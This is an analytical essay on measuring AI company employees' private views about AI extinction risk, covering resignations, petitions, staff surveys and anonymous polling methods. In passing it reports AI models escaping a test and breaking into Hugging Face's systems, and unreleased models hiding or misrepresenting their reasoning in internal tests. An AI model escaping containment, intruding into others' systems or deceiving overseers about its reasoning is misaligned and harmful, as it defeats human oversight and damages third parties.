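Suppose an employee who speaks up alone would suffer a penalty of 12 units, and people who speak up share the penalty equally. If two others spoke up too, she would suffer only 4. If keeping quiet causes her 4 units of discomfort, she will speak once two others have, so her threshold is 2. If she becomes more worried and her discomfort rises to 6, her threshold falls to 1.

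Suppose ten employees have thresholds from 0 to 9, where a threshold is the number of colleagues who must speak before that employee will. The first speaks without waiting for anyone, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for the third. This continues until all ten have spoken. If the second employee's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people.

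| Thresholds of the ten employees | Number who speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |

The four groups are almost identical, with an average threshold of either 4.5 or 4.6. But an outsider who heard only the people who spoke would think that everyone in the first group was alarmed and that the second contained a single crank. The number of public warnings can therefore jump from one to ten when only one person becomes slightly more worried.

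The model also explains why earlier resignations had little effect. Each may have been one supporter short of prompting the rest to follow. But the model is hard to refute, because nobody can observe the thresholds in advance and almost any outcome fits some set of them.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a petition about slowing AI development in July, which doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation, that employees are waiting for enough others to speak first. What the others say may matter as well as how many there are. Signing a request to the government is safer than announcing that your employer's technology may kill everyone, so a large number of signatories may not protect someone who makes that announcement. If so, Hubinger's post may have done more than Coxon's to reduce the risk for others, because he kept his job.

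### Whether people had changed their minds

Another possible explanation is that employees had become more worried. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees of several AI companies met to discuss what to do, according to nine people who spoke to the New York Times, and many agreed that AI was developing too fast.

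Coxon told the newspaper that incidents like the break-in had increased his concern until "eventually it kind of snapped". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board that week, wrote that he now believed there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term (Ghaffary, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*).

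Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that he posted this a few hours before Coxon resigned, so he can't have been reacting to the resignation.

The change may have begun before the break-in. The AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among the people he knew at AI companies had started to shift in June. He attributed this to what they were seeing in internal tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that his account reflects only his personal experience.

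Other evidence suggests that many employees had held these opinions for years. People in Anthropic's chat treated Coxon's claims as familiar. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years, told the BBC that AI employees had not suddenly decided the previous week that AI would kill everyone. The timing also fits a cascade. Hubinger posted on the same day as Coxon, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote on 11 September that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine experts by 10 September. The Hugging Face break-in had happened weeks earlier, so it doesn't explain why so many people spoke in the same few days.

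Both explanations are probably partly right. Events over the summer made some people more worried, which would have lowered their thresholds, and Coxon's post then prompted people who had been worried for longer to speak publicly. The two explanations differ mainly in how far private opinion had moved. If it had moved a long way, surveys from 2025 would be out of date. If it had barely moved, people who judged employees' opinions by their public statements had been underestimating their concern all along. Finding out would require asking the same people the same question in confidence before July and again after September.

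### Employees who find the warnings laughable

The BBC spoke to people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and who doubted that AI would cause mass death. Asked about the warnings, some replied only "Lol" or "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së*, an Albanian-language account of the BBC article. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because he offered little detail or evidence. For example, Coxon had mentioned AI agents making and using biological weapons without explaining how.

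Two of the people the BBC interviewed gave their names. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. The other, Jain, thought people were laughing partly because the warnings were so old, but he had just founded a company that works on AI safety. Someone can find a warning tiresome without thinking it is false, so a reply of "Lol" is a poor guide to how likely that person thinks the outcome is.

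Sceptics outside the largest companies also spoke openly. Sara Hooker, who used to work at Google and co-founded the AI company Adaption, said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that she didn't find extinction a credible risk, but saw serious dangers in misinformation and in AI agents with access to bank accounts. She pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once thought the GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and that it now seems quaint. She also asked why leaders who say they are afraid don't act on their fears, since they control the technology.

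The BBC's sceptical sources were unnamed, which suggests that optimists as well as pessimists may be keeping quiet. At a company where colleagues take extinction seriously, an employee who thinks the idea is silly may not say so. This seems most likely at Anthropic, where, by Coxon's account, staff understand the stakes well. If some of them are only pretending to agree, "what we've all been saying" would overstate how many people believe it. But the sources' anonymity doesn't show that they feared their employers, because mocking a departed colleague to a journalist could damage anyone's reputation.

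### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people thought Hubinger's post was either a blunder or a calculated attempt to promote Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messages could be "PR and marketing". Ghaffary writes that critics have, over the years, accused technology leaders of using warnings to advertise how capable their products are, to present themselves as the best people to control them, or to encourage rules that suit the largest companies. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

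If the critics are right, employees are less afraid in private than in public. Coxon claimed the opposite, at least about senior people. The messages in Anthropic's internal chat support him, since the employees who agreed with him there weren't addressing investors or customers. But colleagues could read what they wrote, and whoever showed the messages to a reporter may have picked the ones that made the point best.

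Coxon's finances also count against the charge. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon told Axios he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This rules out one motive for him, but Hubinger and Marks were still employees, and executives have much more at stake.

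It isn't clear that fear of AI helps a company sell shares. Hall also pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such values. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers use, dismissed the fears as a distraction, although he would profit if people believed AI was extremely powerful. Anthropic's share price is inconclusive too. The shares fell below their initial price in early trading on 24 November, the day Axios reported that employees were afraid of unreleased models. They rose about 7% when news of Amodei's delay came out, but index funds had to buy the shares that same day.

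The charge that warnings are marketing is more plausible for a company's official statements than for what individual employees say. A company can choose which fears to publicise and when, and its choice can vary with the audience, as Anthropic's two descriptions of its training delay show. But a fear can be both sincere and good for business, so evidence that a warning helped Anthropic would not show that the person who gave it was lying.

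### Axios and its two dozen sources

The November report described much bleaker private opinions than the BBC's had. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Her sources said that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

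OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story about confidential work. Their accounts can establish that the tests and the arguments took place, especially if people at both companies described them independently, but not how many employees agree. Mills describes the sources only as familiar with the internal debates. Even if 25 of them worked at Anthropic, they would have been less than 0.5% of its staff.

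Suppose 100 of a company's 5,000 employees (2%) think its models are too dangerous to release, another 100 think such fears are laughable, and the rest are somewhere in between. A reporter could quote 25 people from the first group in one article and 25 from the second in another, and every quotation would be genuine. The BBC and Axios reports are therefore compatible, and neither shows which view is more common.

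People who were content with their company's plans had little reason to confide in Mills, so her sources were probably more worried than their colleagues. But some of the most worried employees may also have refused to talk, because so few people know about unreleased models that an employer could more easily trace a leak. Their silence would make the workforce seem calmer than it is. Contented employees who stayed silent probably far outnumber worried ones who did, but nobody has measured either group.

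### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

A staff survey avoids some of these problems because it also reaches people who would never call a reporter. Anthropic polled its employees from 9 to 12 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and four weeks before Coxon resigned, and 1,334 answered. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults later the same month, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The employees and the public had very different expectations.

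| Forecast | Anthropic staff | US adults or workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |
| Average share of my work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| US economic growth in 2030 (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The first two rows come from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October. NDTV reports the third, and the Chinese news report *Anthropic 内部调查* (IT之家) gives the growth figures. It adds that most Anthropic staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% by 2030, compared with 4.2% at the time. Anthropic was evidently willing to publish some forecasts that made its products look bad.

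Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, which suggests that access to unreleased models may not explain the gap. About a quarter of each group thought AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of Anthropic's staff.

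People who expect slow AI progress are therefore almost absent from Anthropic's poll. Some may have ignored it, but most had probably never applied to work there. AI Impacts suspected the same kind of selection among researchers working on general AI. So the staff's agreement is weak evidence of what experts elsewhere think.

Nonresponse is a smaller problem. If Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in August, as it did after the share sale, a quarter of them answered. The share of all employees who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would then be 23% if none of the nonrespondents expected one, and 98% if all of them did. But for that share to fall below half, employees who expected such a discovery must have been ten times as likely to answer as those who didn't, which is hard to believe of a poll inside a single company.

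It is harder to rule out that employees shaded their answers, because their employer was asking the questions. An employee might give the answer that fits the company's mission, particularly on how fast AI will improve. TecnoAndroid also points out that Anthropic sells AI in a market where a company's value depends on what people expect AI to do.

The study's key findings are about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect work, not whether it will kill anyone. They confirm that Anthropic's employees expect very fast progress, but they can't show how many are pessimistic about risk.

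When Morning Consult asked US adults about Nobel-level discoveries again in September, 44% expected one by 2030, up from 39%. If Anthropic had asked its staff to estimate extinction risk in August and again in late September, the answers could have shown whether Coxon's resignation had changed what they believed or only what they were willing to say.

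## Open letters, recorded testimony and other volunteered opinions

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", and 1,334 people answered Anthropic's staff survey in August. The totals are almost equal, but only the survey let people record disagreement. Employees who disagreed with the petition could only leave it unsigned, so the signature count doesn't distinguish them from employees who had never heard of it.

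### What a list of signatures measures

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by thezvi, includes Andrew Trask's count that 546 of the 5,567 people who named Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn had signed the petition by the evening of 28 July, the day it appeared. About 10% of the staff had therefore put their support on record, but the share who agreed could be anywhere from there to 100%. A petition gives no upper limit because nobody can sign against it, whereas even the AI Impacts survey gave an upper limit of 91% for the share of worried researchers.

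If half of Anthropic's staff agreed with the petition, about one in five of those who agreed signed it. If 90% agreed, about one in nine did. Neither rate would be surprising, so the number of signatures is little help in estimating how many staff agreed.

A company with no signatures is even harder to interpret. thezvi noted that no one from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had signed the petition. Staff there may have opposed it, feared their employer, or never received it.

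The lower limit may also be too high. It counts everyone willing to endorse a particular sentence, and some may have signed because their boss or friends did. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed.

### The 2023 statement and the 2026 petition

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

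*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, warns that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. It does not mention extinction. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

| | 2023 statement | 2026 petition |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Extinction | Progress that outruns understanding and control |
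| Request | Treat the risk as a global priority | Build the means to slow AI down, in case they are needed |
| Whose names appear | Researchers and public figures the organisers considered prominent enough | Employees of AI companies |
| Anonymous signatures | The organisers wanted well-known names | 267 of the first 1,134 |
| Share of staff | Unknown | About 4% across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

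The Center for AI Safety checked people's work email addresses and published only the names of sufficiently prominent signatories, because it thought this would give the statement more authority. The length of its list is therefore almost meaningless as a measure of opinion, since a thousand more signatures from junior researchers would not have changed it.

Pollsters have since asked people other than the signatories whether they agree with the 2023 sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The respondents were not AI experts, but they could disagree, so the results provide some information about opposition that a list of signatories can't.

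The 2026 petition is more informative about staff because outsiders can compare the number of signatures with the size of each company. They can also count the anonymous signatures, using a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Share of signatures that were anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
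| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | About 24% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | About 17% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | About 35% |

The figure for Google is probably too high, because its staff total seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while some signatories work elsewhere in Google, such as in its cloud business. All three shares also include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. thezvi points out that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, and suspects that the organisers focused on them.

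Google employees who signed the petition were twice as likely to do so anonymously as those at OpenAI. One possible reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. But Notebookcheck reports that the two companies endorsed the petition only after it was public, so the first signers couldn't rely on their support.

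Meta does not fit this explanation well. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a post against the petition's approach on the same day, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), although Meta's chief scientist had signed. Yet only about 11 of Meta's 62 signatures were anonymous, roughly the same proportion as at OpenAI. Meta's signatories may have signed before they knew what Zuckerberg thought. Or the employees with most to fear may not have signed at all, since even anonymous signatories had to trust the organisers, who verified their identities.

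### How mild wording gathers people who disagree

thezvi, who supports the petition, thinks its wording was chosen to attract as many signatures as possible without losing the point. The drafters asked for preparation rather than action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and left out the worst dangers. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

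Seventy people had added comments by the end of the first day, and the comments show wide differences of opinion among signatories that the signature count does not record. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace of progress was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI down carelessly could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to an improvised reaction in a crisis. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them.

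David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also signed. He later resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety culture, but he was not especially worried about human extinction, according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Evan Hubinger signed too, and in September he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In July, nobody could have told from the list of signatories that the two differed on this risk.

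An example with invented numbers shows how much the wording matters. Of 1,000 employees, 450 put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 400 at 10%, and 150 at 50%. Each employee can accept a statement only if their estimate is high enough, and a tenth of those who can accept it sign.

| Estimate needed to accept the wording | Employees who could sign | Signatures | Average estimate among signatories |
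|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 12% |
| 10% | 550 | 55 | 21% |
| 50% | 150 | 15 | 50% |

Milder open letters attract more signatories, and those signatories are less worried. So if one letter gets ten times as many signatures as another, the reason may be that its drafters asked people to agree to less.

The 2023 statement was blunter about the danger but gave no probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably consider the risk a global priority, and so could one who puts it at 90%.

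### What signing is for

John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the petition because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose the managers of two rival companies each assign a value of 4 to slowing down together, 3 to continuing at full speed, and 0 to slowing down alone. Each gains by slowing down only if the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. Both prefer the joint slowdown, but neither knows the other's preference.

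Now a pollster tells each of them, in confidence, that the other would prefer it too. Each knows that the other is willing, but not that the other has had the same message. The first manager may reason that her rival still thinks he is alone and will carry on at full speed, so she does too. If they both sign a public list instead, each can see the other's name and knows that the other can see theirs, which removes this doubt. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, made the same point in his comment, saying that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies, and in China and the US, see that the others also want to slow down.

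After the pollster's visit, the two managers can have accurate beliefs about each other and still fail to act, so this is not pluralistic ignorance.

A signature meant to influence other people is partly strategic, so someone may sign a statement they find too weak because it is the one most likely to unite their colleagues. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and that showing broad agreement seemed a valuable step, so his signature understates his concern. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his endorsement "a bit of a conflicted" one because he distrusts what governments might do with AI, so his signature may overstate his support.

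Anonymous signatures add to the total, but colleagues can't tell from them whom they can count on. Because the petition was mildly worded, everyone at these companies could know after July that hundreds of colleagues wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many of them feared for their lives. Jacob Coxon, Samuel Marks and Andreas Kirsch had signed by name, as Hubinger had, before they made much stronger statements in September. The petition may have emboldened them, or they may have signed it because they were already worried enough to speak.

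### Palisade's interviews

After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a risk he considered absurdly high.

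According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges that it approached interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. By the time of that report, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon.

Selection could therefore have favoured worried people at three points: the invitation, the decision to take part, and the choice of which interviews to publish first. Suppose that 20% of employees are worried, and that at each point a worried person is twice as likely to get through as anyone else. A worried person is then eight times as likely to end up in a published interview (2 × 2 × 2), and two-thirds of the published interviews will be with worried people. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead, and without any single step looking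 very unfair. There is no evidence that the third step was biased here, and Palisade may simply not have finished editing the other ten interviews.

The interviews are useless for estimating how many employees are worried, but they are much better than a survey at showing what worried people think and why they act as they do. Nanda said he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, had left the company because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

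Irving also disagreed with the petition's premise that competition puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. A list that labeled both him and the signatories "worried" would omit this disagreement, which matters a great deal for policy.

Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that when Mary Phuong of DeepMind was asked whether the warnings were marketing, she advised viewers to distrust what she said because the company pays her. The advice is sensible, though her pay could bias her in either direction.

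### Two groups that chose to take part

Surveys of volunteers produce numbers that look like those from surveys of a whole profession. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The following month Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a similar question to people who came to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

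| Group | How they came to answer | Number | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI Impacts wrote to authors at leading venues | 1,321 | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 1,489 | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Came to an invitation-only summit and let the organisers share their answers | 59 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk | Chose to attend | 89 | About 50% |
| The same people after the talk | Stayed and answered again | 89 | About 70% |

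The safety leaders were much more worried than AI researchers in general, which is unsurprising because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. The lowest estimate in the group was 5%, while about four in ten researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave less than that to an extremely bad outcome. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to a particular cluster of opinion, and had circulated essays by some of its central figures.

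Forecasters who expected slow progress were missing as well. Every safety leader gave a date between 2027 and 2045 for a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs. In AI Impacts' surveys, many researchers expected full automation much later.

Selection had removed the lowest estimates, but the leaders still disagreed strongly about risk. Their estimates ranged up to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, and the middle half ran from 14% to 50%.

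The Harvard audience was twice as pessimistic as the safety leaders, although few in it worked on the subject. Part of the gap may come from the question, since Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But people's reasons for taking part also matter. A career in AI safety attracts people who think the problem is serious and that they can do something about it, whereas a talk with that title can attract anyone who is frightened. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the arguments gave estimates much like those of people who knew little, so knowledge doesn't explain why the audience was so worried.

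Response rates are worth comparing only between surveys whose organisers chose whom to invite in a similar way. About 129 of the 180 people present answered the first questionnaire, a response rate of 72% compared with AI Impacts' 15%, but most of the selection had happened before anyone handed out the questions.

The same 89 people answered before and after the talk, so the rise to 70% doesn't reflect a change in who responded. Kestin raised counterarguments during the event, and the polling was anonymous, but some people may still have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

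### Why worried people may still keep quiet

These people all volunteered, so their opinions don't show how many equally worried people were unwilling to take part. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Their answers were more pessimistic than the estimates previously published by people in the same field. In the discussion that followed, Bensinger suggested several reasons for the difference, most of them unrelated to losing a job.

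He argued that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a prophet of doom. He thought this had led scientists to understate the danger of COVID-19 in early 2020. An unusual view also takes more work to defend, because more people will demand an explanation. If the first person to publish an estimate happens to be an optimist, other optimists may feel encouraged to publish theirs, while pessimists may not.

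Some pessimists may stay quiet because they fear that a public panic about AI could lead to badly designed laws, or convince governments that AI is so powerful that they must race to build it first. The higher someone's estimate of the risk, the more reason they have to worry about this. Bensinger also suspected that optimists tend to trust public debate more, so they see less danger in joining it.

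These motives have different effects when nobody can see who answered.

| Reason for keeping quiet | In public | In an anonymous survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing a job or breaking a contract | Strong | Weak, if people trust the anonymity |
| Fear of sounding like a crank | Strong | Weak |
| Fear of blame for causing a panic | Strong | Weak |
| Reluctance to defend an unusual view | Strong | Weak |
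| Fear of actually causing a panic or a race | Strong | Remains, if the results will be public |
| Distrust of public debate | Strong | Remains, if the results will be public |

Anonymity protects forecasters themselves, but it doesn't reassure someone whose only worry is how readers will react to the result. That person has less reason to avoid a large survey, because a single answer barely changes the mean. AI Impacts' 2023 question about extinction had 1,321 answers with a mean of 16.2%, and one more answer of 90% would have raised the mean by less than 0.1 points. Among the 59 safety leaders, it would have raised the mean by almost a full point. But many people may reason the same way. If 100 researchers who would have said 90% had stayed out of the 2023 survey for fear of a panic, including their answers would have raised the mean to about 21%.

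Bensinger's survey can't show which of these motives matter most. He offered them as one of several possible explanations for the gap, which he had expected mainly because he had talked to people at various organisations over the years. Nearly two-thirds of the people he contacted did not reply, and the most worried may have been the keenest to reply. If the same people gave higher estimates anonymously than under their own names, fear for their reputations would be the likelier explanation.

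The motives he described can also keep optimists quiet, because a view is harder to defend when the audience finds it unusual. The general public in 2021 probably thought the risk of extinction was low, but at a summit where the median estimate is 25%, someone who thinks the risk is close to zero has the most to explain.

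## Survey methods for opinions that people are reluctant to give

Some experts keep quiet because they think, perhaps wrongly, that their colleagues would find their views odd. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, looked for such mistakes among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. In May and June 2022 they asked researchers whether they agreed with each of a series of opinions about the field. Respondents then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five 20-point bands.

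Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. The published results cover only those 327, about 5% of the 6,323 researchers with that record. A shorter version with the same title (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) lists the expected and actual agreement for every statement.

| Opinion | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
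| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field should draw more on other sciences, such as cognitive science | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of models) | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| Most research in the field has dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
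| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

The first row is a clear case of pluralistic ignorance. Researchers expected almost half of their colleagues to believe in scaling, but only about one in six did. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses were off by 21 points on average, slightly more than those who were "slightly confident".

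The average guess about catastrophe was almost exactly right, so NLP researchers as a group do not seem to have underestimated in mid-2022 how many of their colleagues were worried. But large individual errors can cancel out in an average. If two-thirds of respondents had chosen the lowest band and one-third the highest, the average would also have been about 37%, even though every respondent would have been wrong.

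The comparison also depends on who answered, because respondents were guessing the views of the whole field. Twitter was the most common way they heard about the survey, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as the rest, their true share of the field would be 22% instead of 36%, and the guesses would be 15 points too high. The result on scaling is less sensitive to this kind of bias. For the guess of 47% to be right, believers in scaling would have to be less than a quarter as likely to answer as everyone else.

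Agreeing that a catastrophe is "plausible" is also different from forecasting one. About 23% of respondents agreed with that statement and also thought the field would have a good effect on the world. Others told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed if the statement had used a milder comparison than nuclear war. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed more often than respondents overall.

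A researcher who learns that a third of her colleagues share her worry may find it easier to speak. That won't help much if she fears her employer, who may object however many colleagues agree with her. In that case, she needs a way to answer the survey without revealing her opinion to her employer.

### Rolling a die before answering

*Randomised response*, a statistical method that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, lets people answer without revealing their own opinion. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many employees of an AI company see at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe. Each employee rolls a die where nobody else can see it. Those who roll a 1 must answer "yes" and those who roll a 6 must answer "no", whatever they think. The rest answer truthfully.

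Suppose 40% of the answers are "yes". About one-sixth of all employees, or 16.7%, had to say "yes" because of their die roll. The other 23.3 points came from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so the pollster can calculate the true share as 23.3 ÷ 66.7, or 35%.

An employee who said "yes" can always say that the die forced her answer, but this protects her only partly. In this example, a manager who saw her answer could work out a 73% chance that she was worried, up from 35%. If she had said "no", the chance would be 10%. Forcing more of the answers would protect her better but make the results less precise.

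The die makes the results less precise than those of a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, it raises the margin of error from about 3 points to 4.6. The pollster would need about 2,400 respondents to get back to 3 points.

The method also relies on people following the instructions. An unworried employee who rolls a 1 has to give an answer that she doesn't believe and that could get her into trouble. If a quarter of those who roll a 1 say "no" instead, the share of "yes" answers falls to 36% and the estimate falls from 35% to 29%. A virtual die on the company's own survey page would make this problem worse than a die from home would, since employees might suspect that the page records the roll.

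### Counting statements instead of choosing them

In a *list experiment*, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. The pollster divides them into two groups at random. The first group might see three harmless statements, such as "I often work on Sundays", "I would like to live abroad" and "I prefer tea to coffee". The second sees the same three plus "My company should stop training larger models". If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.7, the extra 0.3 must come from the fourth statement, so about 30% of employees agree with it.

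This method is easier to understand than the die, and nobody has to say anything false, but the harmless statements add a lot of noise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 statement, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063. The margin of error is about twice that, or 12 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 42%.

A margin of 3 points would require about 17,000 respondents, nearly as many people as AI Impacts contacted in 2023. With the 2,778 who answered, the margin would have been about 7 points. That would be enough to tell whether worried researchers were a small minority or a majority, but not to detect whether respondents had modestly shaded their answers.

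An employee who agrees with all four statements also loses her protection, because answering "four" reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one. If 5% of the second group say "three" to avoid this, the estimate will be 5 points too low. Pollsters therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them.

A list experiment, or a yes-or-no question with answers randomized by a die, measures only how many people put the risk above a single threshold. To learn how much employees disagree, a pollster would have to ask separately how many put it above 1%, above 10% and above 50%. The answers would show roughly how opinions are distributed, but each would have a wide margin of error.

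### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec proposed a different approach in 2004, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. It doesn't hide anyone's answer. It pays people to be honest, even when nobody can check whether they were. Like the NLP researchers, respondents give their own answer and predict how many people will give each possible answer. In its simplest version, the score of someone who gives answer k is

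log(xₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + the sum over all answers j of xⱼ × log(yⱼ ÷ xⱼ).

Here x is the share of people who gave a particular answer, y is the respondent's own prediction of that share, and ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions (for two predictions, the square root of their product). The first part rewards people whose answer is more common than the group predicted, and the second penalises inaccurate predictions. Someone who predicts an even split when the real one is 60–40 loses about 0.02.

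The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a field is equally likely to be alarmed, with 60% of researchers worried, or calm, with 20% worried. A worried researcher reasons that people like her are more common in an alarmed field, so she puts the chance that the field is alarmed at 75% and expects 50% of her colleagues to be worried. An unworried researcher puts that chance at 33% and expects 33% to be worried. If everyone else answers honestly, the first part of the score works out as follows.

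| Answer | Score if the field is alarmed | Score if the field is calm | Average a worried researcher expects | Average an unworried researcher expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Worried" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "Not worried" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both researchers expect to score higher by telling the truth, whether or not they hold the majority view. In the NLP survey, if we use ordinary averages in place of geometric means, a researcher who rejected the statement about scaling would have scored about +0.45, and one who accepted it about −1.02. On catastrophe, the predictions were accurate, so both answers would have scored close to zero.

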